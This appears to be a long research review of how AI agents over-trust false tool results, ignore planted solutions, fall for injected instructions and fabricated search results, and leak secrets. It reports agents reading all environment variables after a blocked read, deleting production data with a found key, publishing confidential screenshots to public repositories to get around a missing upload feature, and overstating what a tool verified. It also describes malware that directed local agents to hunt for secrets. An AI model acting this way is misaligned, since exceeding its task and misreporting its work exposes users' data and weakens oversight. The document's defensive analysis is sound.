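No search tool or filter catches every error, so an agent will sometimes read something false. What it does then depends on how the model weighs the text against what it already knows. For this reason, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) argued for improving the model that reads the results, after Google's AI summaries had told people to put glue on pizza. The study gave six models documents with altered facts. When GPT-4o had been right without the document, it switched to the document's false answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the document was right, the six models stuck to their own wrong answers in just 4% to 7% of cases.

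Wu and colleagues also pointed out that a test containing only false documents would reward a model that ignored every document. Anyone testing a way to reduce over-trust therefore also has to measure how well the model still uses correct text.

### False results from three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, most of them small or mid-sized, as agents on three tasks. In the first, agents searched the web to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In the second, agents asked a sub-agent (a helper model) to summarise papers and novels, and each summary contained one false main claim. In the third, agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The test software multiplied or divided every number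 the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains false content, among runs in which a tool returned that content. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Correct without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
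|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Agents repeated absurd results less often. They repeated unrelated answers from search results, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, in 12.6% of runs, and code output that was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 in 24.5%.

A model may reject most false results from one tool but adopt most of those from another. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, adopted 4.9% of the false code results but 67.7% of the false search results. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without any tool, yet gave the false number in 60.4% of runs with a tool.

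Four stronger models did somewhat better with search. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the false answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model tried each question only once, so the override rates are rough. For Sonnet 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

Errors from several tools add up. In one set of tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% right when both tools worked, and between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned false results.

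### When it makes sense to follow the tool

A high override rate doesn't by itself prove bad judgement. Let $q$ be the chance that the model is right on its own and $t$ the chance that the tool is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the tool are

$$\frac{t\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-t)}$$

If the model alone is right 55% of the time, about the average in the search task, and the tool is right 95% of the time, the odds favour the tool by 15.5 to 1 when the two disagree, so the agent should follow the tool. But if the model is right 99% of the time on some kind of question, the odds favour the model by about 5 to 1.

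An agent that sensibly trusted a usually reliable search engine would have scored badly on the search test. The rewriting removed the right answer from the results, so nothing in them contradicted the false one, and many of the questions were about facts that change.

Sensible trust can't explain all of the findings, though. On facts that never change, agents still dropped answers they had got right on their own in 53.9% of cases. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when unaided, but several named Albert II after reading the altered results. With code, agents adopted 14.7% of the results with the wrong sign, a mistake often visible without any calculation.

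Larger models in the study generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite trend among small Qwen2.5 models. Their agents sorted research papers by subject using a separate prediction program. The agents' answers matched the program's about 60% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 98% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The program also provided a score that flagged its likely mistakes, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model made a single call and never checked the score. The smallest model may have matched the program less often partly because it had trouble using the tool, since it lost accuracy when it departed from the program's answer.

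Agents can also assume that a tool checked more than it did. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that did not assess whether the recorded locations were plausible, then said that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

### Noticing a conflict and repeating the error

Many agents showed signs of doubt before they gave the false answer. Yang and colleagues found that when two Qwen models adopted false code output, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of runs, and the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. In the search task, the Qwen models mentioned a conflict in about half of such runs. The two GPT models did so in less than 15%, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit doubts.

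Very little of this reached the user. Across the search and code tasks, agents included a warning in 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. Muse Glimmer wrote most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%. Similarly, in the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a model correctly reported a wall and then walked into it.

Agents also made more tool calls when the results were false, especially when running code. Running the same code again couldn't help, because the harness multiplied every output for a problem by the same factor. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew.

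Models seem far more likely to repeat a false code result when it comes from a tool than when it comes from a user. Six of the models gave the false result in 40.2% of runs when the tool returned it, but in only 1.8% when a user's message stated it. For search results, the rates were similar (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user). One likely reason for the difference is that a model can redo a sum but can't look up a fact without a tool. Whether the text was labeled as tool output or a user message may not fully explain the gap for code, because the prompt in the tool runs also told the model to use the code tool.

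### Remedies for over-trust

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt. They told the agent to check a result against its own knowledge before answering ("compare"), to make a different follow-up call if the two conflicted ("verify"), or to report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). The table gives averages for six models, in percent.

| Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
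|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy with correct results | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search: adoption of false results | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent: accuracy with correct results | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent: adoption of false results | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code: accuracy with correct results | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code: adoption of false results | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

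The "Compare" instruction reduced adoption of false results the most in search and with sub-agents, but it also made agents less accurate when results were correct. In search, nearly all of this loss in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The model also received false results on about half as many questions, which suggests that the instruction led it to search less.

"Verify" had no such drawback, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Their test probably understates its value in search, because every follow-up search returned the same false answer. Outside an experiment, a second search will often find a better answer.

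*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how bad search results affect an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The model scored 44.8 out of 100 with sound search results, 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence, and 4.7 when every search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages, so persistently bad results were worse than none. When only the early results were misleading, the score recovered to 39.1. Prompts that urged the agent to be sceptical helped only a little, and an agent that rejects a bad result still needs to get a reliable answer from somewhere else.

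The harness can sometimes check a tool's result itself. For example, a tool may report a timeout even though an order went through, and an agent that believes the report will place the order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that lets the agent retry only after checking that the action hasn't already happened. The wrapper made agents more reliable without changing the model.

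#### Labels, training and steering

Tool providers could label how reliable each search result is. When Yang and colleagues labeled false results "low" and told models to consider the label, average adoption of those results fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the label "high", it was 74.9%. Naming a source made little difference, and models adopted results attributed to Reuters about as often as those attributed to Reddit (72.2% and 72.0%). The researchers did not label correct results, so how a mistaken "low" label would affect their adoption is unknown. A provider that could reliably identify false results would do better to remove them than to label them.

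They also trained three models to resist false search results. Each cell of this table shows the change in accuracy with correct results, then the change in the adoption rate, both in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate successful runs with correct results | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitate those and runs that resisted false results | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
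| Learn from pairs of answers to prefer the resistant one | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only learning from pairs reduced adoption in all three models, and the reductions were small. Reinforcement learning, which had helped models ignore distractors in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, had almost no effect here. All the examples for the first three methods came from Qwen3-30B, which may be why imitation harmed the other two models more. Each training run used fewer than 500 questions or examples, so the results are weak evidence of what a large company could achieve with far more data.

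The last remedy, activation steering, changes a model's internal state as it writes. Yang and colleagues first found that a simple classifier could detect from this state, almost without error, whether a code result was correct, even in runs where the model went on to accept a false one. They then pushed the state further in the direction associated with false results. With a gentle push, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate fell from 58% to 45%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 23% to 29%. With a push four times as strong, adoption fell to 3%, but the model solved only 10% of problems even when the tool was working, down from 100%. In Gemma-4-31B, even the gentle push lowered accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%. A lower adoption rate is therefore an improvement only if the model gives right answers instead.

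### Ignoring a planted solution

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use helpful results they didn't expect by leaving the complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it. For command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and bug reports (SWE-Bench), they put a script called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. For tasks with simulated everyday apps (AppWorld), they added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted merely opening a solution as using it.

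| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: saw it (%) | gpt-oss-120b: used it (%) | GLM-4.7: saw it (%) | GLM-4.7: used it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 | 37.1 | 78.6 | 49.9 |
| SWE-Bench | 98.2 | 17.4 | 53.4 | 5.9 |
| AppWorld | 97.5 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.3 |

The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, but by only 1.0 on SWE-Bench and 2.6 on AppWorld. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, seeing the solution could mean only seeing its file name in a list. A more explicit name didn't get agents to open the file more often on SWE-Bench, where they opened `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7.0% of runs and `SOLUTION.sh` in 8.4%.

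Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents left solutions unused because they suspected a trap, since running an unexplained script would often be unwise. They had a model read what agents wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution they never used, and it found no case of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these agents never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, half of gpt-oss-120b's runs mentioned it or planned around it in some way, but few gave a reason for leaving it alone.

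The agents could use the solutions when something drew their attention to them. Sending gpt-oss-120b a message when the file first appeared, asking it to reflect on what it had just seen, raised use on Terminal-Bench from 37.1% to 53.3%. When the task included an instruction to find and run the file, the agent did so in 95% of runs.

More reasoning also increased use of the solution on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11.1% of runs at low reasoning effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. On AppWorld, use stayed close to zero at every level.

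Engländer and colleagues conclude that the settings that make agents more curious also make them better at ordinary tasks, but only some of their experiments support this. An instruction to investigate every file raised use of the planted solution from 23.1% to 37.1%, and success on the unaltered Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%. However, giving agents a dedicated file editor made them better at fixing bugs but less likely to use a solution they had seen. With gpt-oss-120b in one harness, use fell from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs. The study covers only gpt-oss-120b, two GLM models and versions of Cohere's Command A, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

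### How over-trust and neglect can coexist

Gpt-oss-120b, the one model in both studies, adopted 77.2% of the false search results and 58.0% of the false code results in the first study, but used the planted solution in only 0.5% of its AppWorld runs in the second. It ran at medium reasoning effort in the first study and high effort in the second, but this can't explain the difference, because lower effort made it use the planted solutions even less.

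An agent gets a false search result when it looks for an answer, but it can come across a planted solution without looking for one. In the online shop, an agent that opens `archive/checkout_2023.py` to learn when the discount comes off may accept what it reads there. If the list of files also includes `KNOWN_BUG_discounts.md`, the same agent may pass over it because it was looking for code.

Engländer and colleagues suggest that training causes this. In the example runs that models learn from, tool results nearly always fit the plan of whoever produced the run, so a model could learn to fetch what it expects and act on it without learning to notice anything else. This is a conjecture, though it fits the finding that fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made agents less likely to use planted solutions. But when the researchers tried three kinds of training meant to teach agents to react to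 surprises, none made agents use the solutions more often.

This neglect also resembles the agents' behaviour in the chemistry experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where they left a report unopened and answered from their own files. In both cases, the agents favoured the output they had set out to get.

### Order, past work and a user's guess

An agent's expectations depend partly on what it has already seen. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this with ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds, each containing 19 to 29 short documents. The agent had to answer a question, such as who directed a certain symposium, by searching the documents and choosing which to open.

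In one experiment, the first page of results always contained a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and an irrelevant one. The researchers changed only the order of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, failed to respond too often for a reliable estimate. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, order had a detectable effect on only one model. Petrova and colleagues found that the order of a list hardly matters, but their models only had to name a file, whereas the top result can mislead an agent that has to choose what to open.

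The models went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs, but it never gave the wrong answer in those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. The agents had only three tool calls, and the two documents simply contradicted each other, so declining to choose was a reasonable response. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its runs and Opus 5 in 3%.

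A record of failed searches can also keep an agent on an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu started some runs with a record of ten searches that had followed a dead end, and others with an equally long record of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next moved on to a more productive line of search in 87% of runs after the neutral record, but in 23.5% after the dead-end record. In seven other models, the dead-end record lowered this rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Describing the searches as the agent's own work or somebody else's made no detectable difference. These results give harness designers a reason beyond saving space to clear failed searches from the context.

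In the third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were unaffected. The other models with usable results became less accurate. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell.

| Model | Right answers | Runs in which contrary evidence appeared | Runs in which the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
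| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Luna tended to put the suggested name into its queries, and a keyword search then returned documents containing that name. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often didn't open it. The last three models opened it nearly as often as before but still did worse.

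Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points, although it opened contrary evidence hardly any more often. The same instruction raised the rate at which MiniMax opened such evidence by 7.0 points but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. A developer who measured only whether agents consult both sides would have concluded that the instruction helped MiniMax.

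### Planted instructions and fabricated facts

Retrieved text can also contain instructions written for the agent, such as a line on a web page telling it to do something its user never asked for. Since the model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, it may treat that line as a request from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers train models to give instructions in tool results less weight than those from developers and users, which is called an instruction hierarchy. This training lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, which is one reason to enforce scope limits outside the model.

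That training covers commands, and a false statement need not contain one. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from four companies to rank products, jobs and rental homes, and gave them fabricated search results about nonexistent hazards. The results shifted the rankings of the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most categories. They had little effect on GPT-5.4 and the Grok models, or lowered the ranking of the option they were meant to promote. The same text usually had more influence when it came from the user, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to the instruction hierarchy. But false code output had more influence when it came from the tool, so a model that gives a tool's instructions less weight than a user's may still trust the tool's facts more.

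When the researchers asked directly whether the fabricated hazards were real, most models almost always said no. But the models hardly ever mentioned possible manipulation while ranking, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at most 10% of cases. In one case it called the text fabricated and promoted the option anyway.

Curiosity adds to this risk. Among each company's models, the stronger one was more likely to look up the unfamiliar term, and the models that the fabricated results influenced most were also among the most likely to search. Engländer and colleagues want to encourage agents to follow up on anything unexpected, but this habit will lead them to planted falsehoods as well as useful surprises.

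Telling models to distrust whatever they don't recognise would not solve the problem, because they would also dismiss much of what is new, which is often the reason for searching. Davidson and colleagues had the models rate how real various concepts seemed, and calculated how often a real concept was rated higher than an invented one. For concepts from before 2023, this happened at least 98% of the time with every model. For concepts that had appeared since February 2026, it happened between 56% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

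## How secrets reach the model, and how well limits and filters stop them

A secret can reach a model even if nobody has planted anything for the agent to find. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news article from late November, describes a routine code review in which a coding assistant could not find a configuration file. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. One short command lists every variable, so an agent looking for a single harmless setting can also read a dozen keys.

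The article also describes an assistant that read whole configuration files over ten sessions and exposed production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. Udinmwen writes that agents ignore past warnings because they lack institutional memory. Each session starts with a fresh context, so an earlier warning can affect the model only if the harness saved it and adds it to the new context. The assistant admitted to the leak, but a log of its commands would be better evidence of what it read, because the admission is itself generated text.

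### Leaks into the model and leaks out of it

In the online shop, the payment password enters the model's context when the agent opens `shop/checkout.py`. It leaks out if the agent copies it into a new test and the developer publishes the test. A filter on tool results can keep the password out of the context, but it doesn't protect a password that the developer types into a command, because that password can leak without appearing in a tool result.

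A secret that reaches the model can do harm even if the agent never repeats it, because companies store what their models have read. In November 2026, Cursor disclosed that an attacker had copied stored records of its agents' sessions. A few records contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into other services and then Cursor's internal systems. The credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers.

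### Files that hold more than the task needs

Agents often read a file from the top, so they may take in a secret that occupies only one line of it. Knostic, a security company, describes a customer whose Cursor agent tried to upload an unrelated file to the cloud. The file contained an API key, a credential that lets one program use another's services. The agent was handling the file as a whole, and its task didn't require the key.

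Knostic also reports that Claude Code loaded secrets from `.env` files automatically. It suspects the cause is a common JavaScript package that loads such files when a program starts. Loading a key into a program's memory doesn't put it in the model's context, but commands started by that program can inherit the key. If one of them prints its settings, the key appears in a tool result. A rule on the agent's file tools wouldn't prevent this.

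Some secrets reach the model before the agent calls any tool. Many harnesses start a session by reading an instruction file, in which developers describe the project and how they want the agent to work. Radware's *The New .env* searched public repositories for credentials in nine types of these files. Google keys were the most common, and the file for Google's Gemini leaked credentials most often. Other files contained payment keys or database addresses with the password included.

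In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Developers had apparently written it down for the agent, perhaps so it could run the project without asking. Radware counted leaks to the public, since anyone could read these repositories. But a harness that loads such a file also sends the key to the model in every session, even if the repository is private and the task doesn't involve the key.

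### Searching further after a failure

The assistant in Udinmwen's article read the environment variables only after it failed to find a file. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found more generally in *Agent Meltdowns* that harmless errors, including missing files and blocked reads, can lead an agent to search more widely and expose more than the original request would have.

This complicates the case for putting secrets out of reach. A blocked read is itself a tool result, and the model may respond by looking elsewhere. Suppose a file contains $s$ secrets and a new rule stops an agent that would have read it. Let $w$ be the probability that the agent then widens its search, and $m$ the average number of other secrets it reads if it does. The rule lowers the expected number of exposed secrets only if

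$$w\,m < s$$

If a quarter of blocked agents list the environment variables, and those contain six keys, then $wm$ is 1.5. If the file holds one password, the rule has raised the expected number of exposed secrets from 1 to 1.5. If the developer also removes the keys from the environment variables, $m$ falls to zero for that search and the rule works as intended. Counting secrets ignores their value, and six keys to a test system may matter less than one password to the live database.

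Developers may not know how many other places they need to cover. In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) warns that an agent can do more than the carefully limited rights of its own identity allow. Keys in `.env` files, logs and open command-line sessions let it act as someone else. McDaniel, whose employer GitGuardian sells software for finding exposed secrets, argues that companies should treat agents as insiders. The US agencies CISA and NIST define insider threats to include unintentional harm by anyone with authorised access, so an agent can qualify without ill intent.

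An agent can do more harm by using a key it finds than by revealing it. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, describes an agent that found a key for managing internet domains. The key also gave permission to delete storage volumes, and the agent used it to delete production data, with no attacker involved. Masking the key would not have prevented the deletion, but limiting it to managing domains would have.

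### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. Administrators can set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential". In early 2026 the rule stopped working for some emails. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that the fault was first noticed on 21 January and let Copilot's chat read and summarise labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

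Microsoft said in an advisory that "email messages with a confidential label applied are being incorrectly processed" and attributed this to a code error. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* dates the advisory to 3 February, almost two weeks after the first reports from customers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the inbox was unaffected, but sent messages presumably include the incoming emails they reply to. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

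Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. The objection is fair, because the rule limits what Copilot may process, regardless of what the employee may open. A company may want to keep a draft about redundancies out of an AI system even when the employee using that system is entitled to read it. On Microsoft's account, the fault exposed information to the model but not to employees who weren't authorised to see it.

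The fault also shows that even a filter that catches 95% of secrets in a test set does not protect text that never passes through it. Someone had already labelled the email, so Copilot did not have to recognise a secret in ordinary prose. Checking a label is far easier than telling a random key from a commit hash, but the control still failed because the software did not apply it in two folders.

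Administrators can look for such gaps by putting a labelled message with a made-up fact in each folder and asking the assistant about it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a test of this kind, which began with sending a labelled message. The test would have missed the fault if it had covered only the inbox.

Over-permissive access is a separate problem in workplace search, in which a company has given an employee access to files the employee has no reason to see, such as a salary spreadsheet in a folder shared with everyone. An assistant that respects permissions will still search that folder, so the employee no longer needs to know where the spreadsheet is to find it. Such exposures are less likely to become public than a software fault, because every component is working as designed and there is no advisory to issue. Microsoft's defence would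 apply here too, so it offers little assurance.

### Malware that uses the developer's agent

An attacker can also make an agent look for secrets. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool that developers download about four million times a week, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that the malware prompted AI agents already installed on the developer's computer to find files likely to contain secrets.

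The prompt came from a program on the machine rather than from a web page or another tool result, so this was not indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, but the agent's task was the same as in such an attack. Okta describes the agent as a discovery tool that could adapt to the computer it was on, whereas an ordinary malicious program needs a built-in list of places to search.

A filter on tool results would have helped little, because the attacker wanted the files' locations, and a path such as `.env` isn't secret. Rules in the agent's settings also protect less against malware than against accidents, since malware that can start the agent may be able to change how it starts. The safest protection would have been to keep no long-lived secrets on the computer, because then it wouldn't have mattered whether the agent carried out the search.

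### How secrets get out

Researchers have found many more secrets leaked through agents' files than through agents' answers. For example, the security company Lakera explains that when a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the whole command, including any password in it, to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. A developer who publishes the folder with this file in it also publishes the password.

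In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported how often Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" file had exposed passwords and keys on GitHub. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) says that developers had typed the secrets into the commands themselves. No filter on tool results could have prevented these leaks, because the secrets did not come from tool results.

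News reports differ on how many secrets Claude Code has leaked. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) counts 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in shared settings, earlier versions of projects and published chat transcripts. Slashdot reports 1,122 public copies of the file. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, counts 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, 257 more than InfoQ's two figures combined. All three reports give counts in the low thousands, but none of these totals measures the share of settings files that contain a secret.

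TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of about 46,500 published software packages. Claude Code's settings file was in 428 of them, and 33 copies of it, in 30 packages, held live credentials. That is about one in 13 of the files found and one in 1,550 of the packages scanned. Few packages contain the file, but a developer who publishes it by accident runs a real risk of exposing credentials.

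According to TechTalks, existing scanners often miss these credentials because they focus on known patterns in source code and its history. People may also not expect to find credentials in a settings file. UpGuard, another security company, collected 18,470 Claude settings files from GitHub to study which permissions developers grant, and described such files as not containing credentials. If one in 13 contained credentials, as in the published packages, the collection would include about 1,400 such files. This is a rough estimate because the two samples come from different places.

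#### Screenshots that agents published

In other cases the agent itself published the material. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports that Glow Labs found internal images from more than 300 organisations in over 900 public repositories. Developers had asked agents to prove that a user interface change worked. The agents worked from the command line, but GitHub lets people attach images to a proposed change only through a web browser, so some agents put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them.

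At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen created a public repository in the developer's personal account, with screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. In 93% of such cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where a company's security team would be less likely to look.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5 on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent could not attach screenshots from the private repository, reasoned that they had to be somewhere else, and created a public repository. Using a harmless game made the test safe, but it gave the agent less reason to hesitate than a billing screen would, so the real cases are better evidence that sensitive content doesn't reliably stop an agent.

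Like the missing configuration file, the missing upload feature was an obstacle that the agent worked around, and the workaround spread. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable set of instructions within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using a ready-made tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. An agent that does not retain a warning between sessions can therefore still repeat a harmful method if the harness or a colleague has saved it.

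A filter that searches for key formats would miss a picture of a billing record. To catch it, the filter would have to read text in images and recognise whose data it was. Blocking agents from creating public repositories would be simpler, and would still let them save the images somewhere private for the reviewer. Glow Labs recommends that security teams configure agents not to work unattended.

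That recommendation matches a distinction in the survey of AI-assisted programming by Jha and colleagues, which ranks agents from level 0 to level 5 by what people still approve. At level 3, a person supervises commands or risky steps, while at level 4 the person reviews only the finished work. A level 4 review would have been too late for the screenshots, because the images were already public when the reviewer saw them.

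#### Confidential material in a publishing task

Cyberhaven, which sells data security, tested what agents do when they have confidential material and permission to publish. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents using five models disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 92%.

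The choice of tasks affects this result more than chance does. An agent asked to write for the public from a folder of internal documents has many more opportunities to disclose something than one asked to fix a bug, so the result can't be read as the leak rate of ordinary office work. It is still the most direct evidence in these cases against relying only on the model's judgement, because the agents already had the information and the only remaining protection was their decision about what to publish.

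### Matching the controls to the cases

The three approaches to protecting secrets would have had different effects on these exposures.

| Exposure | Putting secrets out of reach | Filtering tool results | Relying on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables read after a missing file | Works if the variables hold only placeholders | Catches known key formats, may miss passwords | Failed |
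| Key in an instruction file | Works if nobody puts a real key there | Works only if the filter also scans instruction files | Too late to keep the key out of the context |
| Labelled emails in Copilot | Permissions don't help, since the user may open the emails | The label rule failed in two folders | Too late to keep the emails out of the context |
| Malicious Nx package | Works if the computer holds no lasting secrets | Doesn't hide the files' locations | Depends on the agent refusing to search |
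| Passwords in saved commands | Works if a proxy adds the key, so nobody types it | No effect | No effect once the harness saves the command |
| Screenshots in public repositories | Blocking public uploads works; hiding the screen would prevent the task | No effect on images unless it can read them | Failed |

Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach works best of the measures in this table, and nobody has to predict which file the agent will open. It helps less with business data that the agent needs. The agent had to see the billing screen to check it, so the useful limit was on where it could send the picture.

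Filters do poorly partly because so many of the secrets reached the model by a route that a filter on tool results doesn't cover. The redaction in Cursor's stored records missed some credentials, but it may have removed many others that the attacker would otherwise have obtained.

The reported cases make the model's judgement look worse than a fair sample would, because people report leaked passwords but not the times an agent saw a file called `.env` and didn't open it. The cases can therefore show that judgement sometimes fails, and how, but not how often. The same applies to filters and sandboxes, whose successes also go unreported.

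### Counting leaks and finished tasks together

A control can reduce leaks by preventing the agent from working, so its developers need to measure both how often secrets leak and how often the agent completes its task. Zhao and colleagues measured both for one kind of limit in their customer-service experiment. The street check stopped disclosures and let agents complete more tasks, whereas agents under the strict policy rule completed almost none.

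That experiment tested protection against confusing two customers, so it doesn't show how much masking a key or hiding a folder hinders a coding agent. The incident reports don't show this either, because they count exposed passwords but not the tasks that would have failed under a stricter rule.

The cost matters for safety too, because people switch off controls that get in their way. Let $L_{\text{off}}$ be the share of sessions that leak a secret without a control, $L_{\text{on}}$ the share with it, and $d$ the share of sessions in which the developer has switched it off. If the developers who do so have otherwise typical sessions, the overall leak rate is

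$$L = (1-d)\,L_{\text{on}} + d\,L_{\text{off}}$$

Suppose 10% of sessions leak secrets without any control. A strict sandbox cuts this to 1%, but it breaks so many tasks that developers disable it in 40% of sessions, so the overall rate is 4.6%. A milder sandbox cuts the rate only to 3%, but developers leave it on in 95% of sessions, so the overall rate is 3.35%. The milder sandbox therefore prevents more leaks in practice, even though it does worse in tests where both are always on.

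Claude Code's saved approvals are a small example of this. Asking before each command is a control, and the "don't ask again" option exists because answering the same question repeatedly is tiresome. But the feature also wrote developers' passwords to a file. Someone comparing only how many dangerous commands each setting blocks would not have found this problem.

#### What is hard to count

Public evidence is much better for secrets that were published than for secrets that reached a model. Anyone can search GitHub for a settings file, and Apiiro, Radware and Glow Labs all found their cases in public repositories. A password that reaches a model leaves traces in a transcript on a developer's computer and in a provider's records, which outsiders can't search. The thousands of published secrets are therefore little help in estimating how many others entered a model's context and stayed private.

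Even for secrets that leak out, the totals usually don't come with the number of sessions in which an agent could have exposed something, so researchers can't use them to estimate the risk per session. Inconsistent definitions are also a problem. For example, accounts conflict over whether the figure of 1,122 refers to secrets or files. In their survey of AI-assisted programming, Jha and colleagues list shared benchmarks and enforceable limits on agents' authority among the field's open problems.

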